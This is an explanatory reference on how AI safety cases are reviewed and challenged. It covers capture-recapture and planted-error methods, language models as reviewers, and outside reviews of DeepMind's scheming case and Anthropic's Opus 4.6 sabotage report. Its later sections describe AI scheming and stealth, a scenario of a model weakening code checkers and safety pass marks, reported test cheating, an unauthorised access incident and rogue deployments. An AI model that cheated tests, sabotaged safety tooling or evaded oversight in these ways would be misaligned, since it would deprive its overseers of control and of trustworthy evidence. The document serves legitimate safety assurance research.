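Barrett and colleagues recommend that several groups test the argument in turn. The team that writes the safety case first attacks its own argument. Then the company appoints internal challengers who know the subject but didn't help build the case. Finally, outsiders review it, as six did with Google DeepMind's argument about scheming. The team revises the safety case after each round and records whatever it can't resolve as residual doubt.

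Proponents of assigning people to attack a safety case argue that its writers want it to succeed and the challengers want to find flaws, so the two biases largely cancel out. They compare this to a trial with a defence lawyer and a prosecutor. But a trial also has a judge who works for neither side, while at most AI companies the developer decides whether the challengers are right. A prosecutor can also demand documents. An outside challenger who sees only the published safety case will be worse at finding undermining defeaters, because these are often in the raw data.

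There is little evidence for using outside challengers. Barrett and colleagues cite a practitioner's report that an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. They also provide a checklist for finding defeaters. A reviewer can check the answers to some of its questions, such as "Have you clearly defined key terms?", but not to "Have you mitigated potential Black Swan Events?", because nobody could show that the answer was no.

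### Can a panel of language models estimate confidence?

Once a team has listed its doubts, it would like to know how much they matter. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for a small part of the hacking argument, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components all holding. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. One component is that the company would switch off its model within a day despite the great harm to its business, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of that.

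A full safety case has many more components, so its calculated confidence would be even lower. Making a case more thorough can also lower the total, because every added claim that is at all doubtful reduces it. The calculation treats the components as independent and all necessary, and an argument with two separate lines of support for the same claim might warrant higher confidence. Practitioners are mostly sceptical of such numbers. In 19 interviews that the paper cites, 13 interviewees had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

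Experts' guesses at these probabilities are hard to reproduce, so Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a language model. They adapted the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each told to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early once the estimates were close enough. In calculating the final estimate, the researchers gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed less between rounds.

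They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better *calibrated* than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its percentages more closely matched how often the events happened. Good calibration alone doesn't show that forecasts are useful. If half of the events happened, a panel that answered "50%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

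The panel then estimated the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters was justified. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, and they varied by 4 to 7 percentage points when the researchers repeated the process. The estimates were meant partly to help decide which defeaters to investigate first, but they are too close together to help much with that. The small variation shows that the method is reproducible, which was one of its aims, but the estimates could still be wrong because 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots whatever roles they play. Some of the defeaters, such as "Developers are disincentivized from shutdowns", also have no clear test of whether they came true, unlike a Metaculus question, which has a date and a yes-or-no answer.

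The panel gave a 19% probability to the eighth defeater, that models scheme and resist the training meant to reveal their abilities. If *h* were 19% in the worked example, a model that lacks the capability would be about five times as likely to fail the tests as one that has it. But the panel's knowledge ended in October 2023, before any of the models discussed here existed. A developer that wanted to use such a number in 2026 would need to give the panel the recent evidence on how often models recognise tests, which might change the estimate a lot.

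## How many flaws do reviewers find, and how many do they miss?

A list of defeaters shows what reviewers found in a safety case, but not what they missed. One way to learn about the misses is to have two people review the case separately and compare their lists. If the lists barely overlap, each reviewer must have missed a lot, and there are probably more flaws that neither found.

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two of the researchers separately reviewed three industrial safety cases and wrote a note on each apparent *fallacy*, meaning a step where the reasoning doesn't support the conclusion. They then met to agree on which were real fallacies.

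The first safety case was for a European plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. In nine pages of diagrams, reviewer A marked 15 fallacies and reviewer B marked 18. Both marked four of these, so together they found 29. One fallacy concerned the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the pilots' training was valid. Three of the four statements supporting this claim said only that someone had specified parts of the training.

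The second was a preliminary argument for managing all of Europe's airspace as one system. In two pages of diagrams, one reviewer marked 10 fallacies and the other marked 8, of which 14 were distinct. Both noticed that the argument covered each region separately and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

The third safety case was for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and both reviewers thought it the most convincing. Reviewer A marked three fallacies and reviewer B marked none, though they later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning. The store is supposed to stay safe for at least ten million years, yet the safety case relies on the assumption that anyone who disturbs it will have roughly today's technology. Greenwell and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how its writers could have avoided that assumption.

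### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Biologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to count animals they can't all see. Suppose they catch 50 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. A week later they catch 40 fish, and 10 of those have tags. If the tagged fish have mixed with the rest, about a quarter of the fish in the lake have tags, so the lake holds about 200.

For reviewers, the flaws that A found are the tagged fish, and B's list is the second catch. In the first safety case, A had found four of B's 18 flaws, which suggests that A finds about 22% of all flaws. Since A found 15, the total would be about 68. In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and have *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

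The estimates in this table are this reference's own calculation, not the study's.

| | Vertical distance | Whole airspace |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 15 | 10 |
| Found by B | 18 | 8 |
| Found by both | 4 | 4 |
| Distinct flaws found | 29 | 14 |
| Estimated total | about 68 | 20 |
| Estimated flaws missed by both | about 39 | 6 |

The waste store has no estimate, because the reviewers had no flaws in common and the formula would divide by zero.

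The estimate of 68 deserves little weight, because nearly all of the overlap problem comes from how the reviewers kept their records. Fifteen of the 29 fallacies were the same weak inference, which the safety case used repeatedly. B marked every instance, while A marked only the first few. If A had marked them all, the lists would have had 26 and 18 entries with 15 in common, and the estimate would have been 31, leaving only about two flaws undiscovered. If the reviewers had counted the repeated inference as a single flaw, A would have found 12 and B four, with one in common, for an estimate of 48. The two readings of these nine pages therefore support totals of 31, 48 or 68, depending on how repeats are counted, and nobody had set a rule for that in advance.

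The small overlaps also make the estimates unstable. With one more flaw in common, the estimate of 68 would have been 54, and with one fewer it would have been 90.

The formula also gives a distorted estimate when some flaws are much easier to see than others, because the easy ones inflate the overlap between reviewers. Suppose a safety case has 20 obvious flaws that every reviewer finds and 100 subtle ones, of which each reviewer finds ten. Two reviewers would each report 30 flaws and have about 21 in common (the 20 obvious ones and one subtle one). The formula would give an estimate of about 43 flaws in total. Since the reviewers had found 39 between them, they would conclude that they had missed about four, when they had missed 81.

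Differences between the reviewers push the estimate the other way. If one is good at spotting bad statistics and the other at spotting ambiguous wording, their lists will hardly overlap, even if together they have found nearly every flaw. This may have happened in the study, where A had more training in logic and found a wider variety of fallacies.

### How well the method works for software

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture much more thoroughly. In a software inspection, several people read a document or a piece of code and list its defects. The team then has to decide whether to inspect it again. According to *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008), earlier researchers tested the method on documents with a known number of defects, so they could compare the estimate with the actual number.

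*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of capture-recapture was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method tends to underestimate the number of flaws, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience.

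Some versions of the method allow for some defects being harder to find than others, and Briand, El Emam and colleagues recommend one of these. But *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that even the best version sometimes gives wildly wrong answers, which could put people off using it. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, concluded that most evaluations favoured the same version and that the field needed experience of using it in practice.

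A safety team can still learn from how much reviewers' findings overlap. If two reviewers find mostly different flaws, the easiest response is to add a third and a fourth. Finding mostly the same flaws is only weak reassurance, since both reviewers may have found the easy ones. Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that a model couldn't scheme, which would be enough to estimate how many flaws they missed if each had kept a separate list before they compared notes.

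An auditor can calculate the overlap between reviewers' findings only if the record shows which reviewer found each problem. A company that uses the cards proposed by Gohar and colleagues could add a line listing everyone who independently found the same problem. It should also decide beforehand how to count repeats.

### Planted errors

Capture-recapture has to guess at the total. An experimenter who plants the errors knows it.

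The best-known experiments that plant errors in papers to test reviewers come from medical publishing. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, on three papers, each containing nine major planted errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them after the first paper made little difference. In an earlier experiment at the same journal, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and reviewers commented on about two.

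A typical reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. If each reviewer independently has a 29% chance of finding an error, three reviewers would together find about 64% of the errors (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would be lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

These rates may not apply to safety cases, because journal reviewers are unpaid and usually spend a few hours on a paper, while a safety case might get months of attention. The rates are similar to the capture-recapture estimates for the first of the three safety cases (22% for A and 27% for B), but those estimates are fragile, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

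Software researchers have used documents with known faults to compare ways of reviewing. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) found that reviewers with a general checklist did no better than reviewers with no particular method. Reviewers did better when each had specific questions aimed at one class of fault. This is a reason to doubt the general checklists that some researchers offer for finding defeaters, and to prefer assigning, for example, one reviewer to the monitoring tests and another to the training history.

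### Do reviewers agree on which objections are good?

A team also has to decide which doubts to spend time on, and reviewers often disagree. The most useful data come from *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model wrote 171 defeaters for two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams.

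In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), two reviewers rated three parts of each defeater: what the flaw is, where it is in the argument, and why it matters. A part scored 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. The paper then measures how far the reviewers agreed, using the statistic Cohen's kappa.

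Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same score to 42 out of 75, or 56%. That sounds moderately good. But both of them gave mostly 2s: the first reviewer gave 55 and the second gave 50. If they had handed out the same scores at random, they would both have given a 2 about 49% of the time (55/75 × 50/75) and both have given a 1 about 8% of the time, for a total of 57%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

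κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the reviewers agreed on this part about as often as they would have by chance.

| Kappa | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Collider | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

They agreed most on where the flaw was, which mostly requires checking whether the text points to a particular claim, and least on why the flaw mattered.

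If most of the defeaters really did have a reasonable rationale, two competent reviewers could agree often and still get a kappa near zero, because kappa can be low when nearly every item gets the same score. But the reviewers disagreed on 33 of 75 items, which is a lot given that they used almost only two of the three possible scores. When a company's record shows that a reviewer dismissed a doubt as unreasonable, an auditor should therefore ask whether a second person looked at it.

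Rohlinger and colleagues propose replacing the reviewers' scores with an automated classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. They report an average *F1 score* of 0.84 (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) and better agreement than the humans had with each other. That comparison favors the classifier, because they tested it mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored differently, so the humans were bound to look inconsistent. The classifier also gave the top score to almost everything, including the "what" part of 47 out of 50 collider defeaters, so its scores are consistent but don't help a team choose between defeaters.

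### What language models find

A language model can list defeaters in minutes, so a team could use the model as an extra reviewer at almost no cost. Researchers have tested this since 2023, and the results vary a lot by model.

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. They gave it one claim at a time from the collider's safety case and from a smaller one about whether a drone has enough battery for its mission, and asked for defeaters. The model had no other information about either system. They compared its answers with 123 defeaters that human analysts had written. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

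The 17 that it missed are the most relevant to assumption-checking, because GPT-3.5 was weak at finding defeaters that challenge a claim's assumptions. One claim about the collider was that a safety system would act only if it lost a certain 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another signal at a similar frequency could mislead the system. The model accepted the choice of signal and looked for other problems.

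It also suggested five reasonable defeaters for the drone that the analysts hadn't thought of, including attacks by birds, which apparently happen quite often.

Viger and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to generate 171 defeaters for two safety cases, and the cases' developers confirmed that 25% were reasonable doubts or real errors. A later talk, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), adds that only about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent or unrelated to the system. Eight practitioners also tried the tool while developing safety cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. In that study, about 23% of the defeaters came only from the humans and about 30% only from the model, so each found some that the other missed.

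Two models are likely to share blind spots, because even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. They will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which makes a capture-recapture estimate too low. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) applied capture-recapture to the defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini Pro listed for the same project. The full lists gave an estimate of about 70 defeaters, and the 20 most important ones gave about 30. Bloomfield calls these figures "not meaningful" but a hint of how the approach might work. Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they did find the general type.

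### Language models as judges

A team could ask a model to grade the whole safety case instead of asking it for doubts. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLMs as Judges* with GPT-4o (2024) and three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They had each model review four assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump that gives patients painkillers, and collected 960 reviews.

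The models' average grades were similar and close to the middle of a five-point scale, but their agreement on individual cases was roughly at chance level. A version of kappa for more than two raters came out between −0.16 and 0.15. A model that gives every case a 3 can seem reasonable if only its average grade is checked.

The written comments were more useful than the grades. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the infusion-pump case gave no evidence for its claim to have dealt with the risk of overdose. But all four models sometimes invented parts of the argument. Some of the assurance cases also broke a basic rule by using the same label for two different items. When asked to list these duplicates, the models didn't always find them all, though a short program could do so every time.

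If the safety case is written in ordinary English, a model may also lose part of a claim before checking it. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 real claims into a simple logical form that a computer can reason about. Gemini changed or lost the meaning of 36 (13%), in one case dropping the words "necessary to support safe operations". Translating the results back into English exposed many of these mistakes, but this can't catch an error the model makes consistently in both directions.

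### NASA's objections

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) reviewed 14 works on the subject for NASA. Eight included some test of whether the proposed use worked, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the tests had shown that it did.

Some of the tests were quizzes. For example, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked the model 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation and gave it the equivalent of an A. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers to such questions are in manuals on the internet, and that knowing the notation is not the same as finding a flaw in a real argument.

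They also argue that a model that reproduces human-written defeaters may be recalling them from its training data, because the examples came from papers published before its training ended. This is a serious problem for the collider safety case, but less so for the drone safety case, which Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written. GPT-3.5 did about as well on the drone case, but this is limited evidence because that case had only six claims and 20 defeaters.

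Another objection is that many published defeaters are just ways the system could fail, such as a loss of power, which engineers already look for in an ordinary hazard analysis. GPT-3.5's five new ideas about the drone were all of this kind. A hazard analysis would probably have found unexpected power drain without a safety case.

Graydon and Lehman's best question is what alternative the model should have to outperform. If the model has mostly learned common patterns of objection, a company could instead write those patterns down and give them to its human reviewers. None of these studies compared a team that used a model with a team that used such a list.

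In a talk given the same month, Viger offered a partial answer, though not as a direct reply. Viger argues that a bad defeater is fairly harmless because an engineer reviews it before anything happens. It creates "false doubt rather than false confidence", so the worst result is excessive caution. This is right about any single defeater. Spending an hour on a problem that doesn't exist is much less harmful than releasing a dangerous system, which could happen if a model wrongly labels a safety case as sound.

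But a long list can create false confidence too. If only a quarter of the suggestions are worth having, a team with 200 suggestions will spend most of its time on the 150 that aren't. It can then report that it considered 200 doubts, which looks thorough even if the one that mattered was never on the list. Bloomfield warns that generating defeaters this way can replace thinking and is "somewhat addictive". Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model is a different task from doing the analysis, and that researchers don't know how well people supervise.

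For now, the reasonable approach is Viger's, to use the model after the humans have made their own list. The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after a first pass. This order also leaves two separate lists, so an auditor can see what the model added.

### Testing reviewers of AI safety cases

The newest model in these experiments was GPT-4.1, from spring 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. A current model may well flag the 10 MHz signal. But repeating the old test wouldn't settle whether newer models are better at finding flaws, because the collider's defeaters have been public for years and a newer model is more likely to have been trained on them.

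None of these studies planted flaws in a safety case for a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's auditors found misbehaviour that the company had deliberately trained into a model, but that tests whether people can find a fault in a model, not in an argument. Yu and colleagues wrote that they couldn't calculate how many flaws their models had missed, because confidentiality meant there was no public set of correct answers.

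A planted-error test would solve both problems if it used an unpublished safety case. A developer could have someone outside the review team plant ten errors in one of its own safety cases, each a false or missing assumption. One might be a monitoring result from an older version of the monitor. Another might be an argument that relies on the chain of thought without mentioning whether the reward function could see it. Several should be assumptions that the text never states, since GPT-3.5 missed those and an assumption register is most likely to omit them. To answer Graydon and Lehman's question, some reviewers would work alone, some with a model, and some with a list of common objections.

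The test wouldn't need to be huge. If unaided reviewers find 30% of the planted flaws and the developer wants to detect an improvement to 45%, each group needs about 160 chances to find a flaw, or 16 reviewers with ten flaws each. The test would need more if some reviewers are much better than others, which they probably are.

The same exercise also gives an estimate of the number of real flaws. If reviewers find 3 of the 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, they are finding about 30% of the flaws, so the safety case probably contains about 40 real flaws, of which 28 are still undiscovered. Unlike capture-recapture, this method works with a single reviewer. It assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, and the person planting them can only plant the kinds of mistake they know about.

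## What have outside reviews of AI safety cases found?

In 2026, outside reviewers examined safety arguments from Google DeepMind and Anthropic for models that the companies had already released. The reviewers repeatedly found the evidence too weak for the conclusion. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's arguments, still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of evidence that Anthropic had not used. The reviews show which flaws outsiders notice and what a developer does about them, but not what share of flaws reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many the arguments contained.

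### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. Two claims support this:

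1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans (the ability to get around oversight unnoticed) and basic *situational awareness* (knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on DeepMind's tests of them.

If both claims are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supports the first by comparing the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

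*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review that took six people about four person-months. The reviewers first studied the Assurance 2.0 method, then read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then spent six weeks checking the logic step by step, imagining routes to severe harm and weighing the test results. Finally, they built three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

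### Terms that DeepMind left open

DeepMind did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, it had written that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was a single incident that costs over $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

The term "internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Chrome and Android. DeepMind did not specify either whether "the model" included the tools, memory and permissions used with it. The reviewers drew their own diagram of such a system with 11 components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model itself.

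The claim also changed within the safety case. The argument diagram has "could not cause severe harm", the abstract has "almost certainly incapable", and much of the text covers only severe harm *through scheming*. The reviewers understood that the diagram's broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In that case, the argument depends on the quality of the oversight as well as on what the model can't do.

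DeepMind expected the safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. But the safety case depends on models being poor at planning and at understanding their situation, and developers are trying to improve both abilities. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. This would be the falsifying condition in an assumption register.

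### Are accidents fair counter-examples?

The reviewers' most important objection is to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They give two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

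Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't refute the premise, but CrowdStrike's loss meets the threshold.

The CrowdStrike incident is a plain counter-example to DeepMind's claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It is weaker evidence against the claim that a *schemer* would need exceptional stealth, because DeepMind could object that its argument is about a model that intends harm and has to avoid getting caught, whereas nobody at CrowdStrike was hiding anything. Still, the incident shows that one disastrous change can pass ordinary checks while looking like honest work, and a saboteur who submitted the same change would have needed no more stealth than the honest engineers did.

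But the saboteur would have to find a harmful change that gets past testing. The accidents that make the news come from the few that did, and nobody counts the ones that testing stopped. If one harmful change in 100 gets through, a saboteur with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company investigated after catching three attempts, the chance would be about 3% (1 − 0.99³). So a saboteur needs much less stealth if its failed attempts pass for ordinary bugs. AI models make many honest mistakes, which supports the reviewers' view.

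A deliberate act would be a better counter-example than an accident. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. He hid an illness from his employer, but he didn't need exceptional stealth because he already had control of the aircraft. The reviewers make a similar point about CrowdStrike, where the damage came from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls.

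The reviewers also describe how a model could do harm on purpose. A model that helps write DeepMind's safety tools could make a code checker skip certain files, or slightly loosen the pass mark on a safety test. Months later, a more capable model could exploit the gap. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate but rising. They argue that the model generally wouldn't need stealth because there would be too much code for humans to check. That seems too strong, since making a harmful change look routine is itself a kind of stealth, though the model wouldn't need to be as good at it as the most skilled humans.

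### Weak evidence about real use

For the second claim, the reviewers asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results were if the model lacked each ability than if it had it. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two judgements about situational awareness. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this work found the process valuable but the results "not directly useful".

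The three counter-cases turn these doubts into arguments against relying on the safety case:

- **The tests can't support the claim.** DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying, the situational-awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggests.
- **Human oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed.** AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can review, and many copies can make the same error at once. Human reviewers also get tired of alerts and come to trust the machine.
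- **Testing the product isn't enough.** Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about how the organisation works.

Unlike a list of defeaters, a counter-case shows how several doubts combine. In the first counter-case, no single test is the main problem. But none of the three counter-cases shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the third would apply to almost any AI safety case that relies on tests of a finished model.

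### How much did the structured analysis add?

The review credits Assurance 2.0 with bringing important concerds to light. Robin Bloomfield co-developed the method and co-wrote the review, so this credit comes from the method's own practitioners. An appendix is less flattering to the method. It reports that many of the points the team later developed were "immediately evident" in the first separate readings, at least once the reviewers combined their notes. They could already tell that the safety case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering noticed more at this stage.

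When the team returned to its first notes at the end, it found four significant points that the structured analysis had *not* developed:

- The safety case is about whether the model can scheme and leaves out how likely it is to try.
- It treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although the ability might be partial.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
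- DeepMind calls this an inability argument, but its reliance on oversight makes it partly an argument about control.

The third and fourth are serious objections. The structured work produced evidence for doubts the team already had, and the reviewers say they would have developed some of these four with more time. The comparison is limited because the same people did both readings and had studied the method the week before the first. A better test would be to give the same safety case to two teams and teach the method to only one.

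The appendix combines the reviewers' separate notes and gives no counts, so nobody can use the overlap to estimate how many flaws they missed.

DeepMind had little involvement in the review. Phuong clarified the top claim before the project began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The acknowledgements thank Phuong for the clarification but mention no comments on the draft. The reviewers say with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending months reconstructing it.

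The review is dated April 2026, 11 months after DeepMind published the safety case. The four months the safety case was meant to cover had passed, so the review came too late to affect any decision that relied on that case. The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as research.

### METR on Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR in February and answered METR's questions on more than two dozen points. Anthropic revised the draft after reading METR's criticisms.

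METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but not negligible. It was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise the tests and METR knew of misbehaviour the tests had missed. In its own capability measurements, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, but it had not checked the two models in the same way. If Anthropic's tests missed mild misbehaviour, they might also have missed something worse.

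METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided.

The February review lists eight significant issues and 15 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. The first significant issue it dropped was that Anthropic had considered only reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a source of misalignment, when earlier stages of training could also cause it. The second was that Anthropic had not described the abilities needed for sabotage in testable terms. Better writing could fix both, but METR's doubts about evaluation awareness remained because resolving them needed new experiments.

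One of the remaining issues was a missing assumption that a single sentence could have restored. In 2025, Anthropic had said its argument depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report left this assumption out, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. An outsider can repeat this kind of check by comparing two public reports.

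The correspondence also revealed faults in the evidence. Anthropic had used a model to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had done a basic manual check of those tasks, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed problems with its SHADE-Arena tests of secret side tasks, and said that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at these tasks than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

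### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none thought so.

At first, three of them had said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, but warned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

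That description was wrong. While METR was preparing its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was therefore 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR had repeated the error in its first review and found it only when it re-examined the survey with more information. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

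The survey's design mattered more than the missing answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 45% or 1%. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

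METR also objected to Anthropic's argument itself, which was that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR said AI could still speed up research dramatically if it wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while humans only chose the direction.

METR (2026) judged the evidence in the report inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but evidence from public use comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model.

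### What insiders and outsiders noticed

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team critiques the company's own risk reports. Bowman and colleagues list Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as the internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report, and Anthropic published the internal review alongside METR's.

METR received a draft of the internal stress-testing review of the Opus 4.6 report. This probably improved METR's review, but it also meant the two sets of findings were not independent, so readers can't use the overlap between them to estimate how many flaws both reviews missed. Anthropic could avoid this problem by withholding the internal review until METR has submitted its own findings.

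METR's correspondence with Anthropic gives a more limited comparison. METR noticed weak inferences, the dropped assumption and cheating in its own tests. Anthropic's employees knew about the failed scans, the faulty SHADE-Arena results and the missing survey answer, and METR learned of these through its exchanges with the company. An outsider who could read but not ask questions would probably have missed all three.

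Neither group knew about a more serious problem. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company learned of this in August, months after both reviews of the Opus 4.6 report. In March, METR had cited several weeks of public use without a major incident as a reason for confidence. That was still true of public use, but the model's overall record was worse than METR or Anthropic realised.

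Anthropic had already disclosed three similar incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. While collecting material to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and then found the fourth incident. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. In this case, the outside review helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to gather its records for METR.

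### More access, less published evidence

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered AI agents in use inside four companies from mid-February to mid-March 2026. METR assessed whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. METR expected this to change within months.

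The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own information or leave the project silently before approving any of that information for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also disclosed that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

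The terms of the reviews varied widely:

| Review | What the reviewers saw | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's scheming case (April 2026) | The published paper and a few clarifications | Could comment on a draft |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Unredacted drafts, internal criticism and answers to questions | Could redact or veto |
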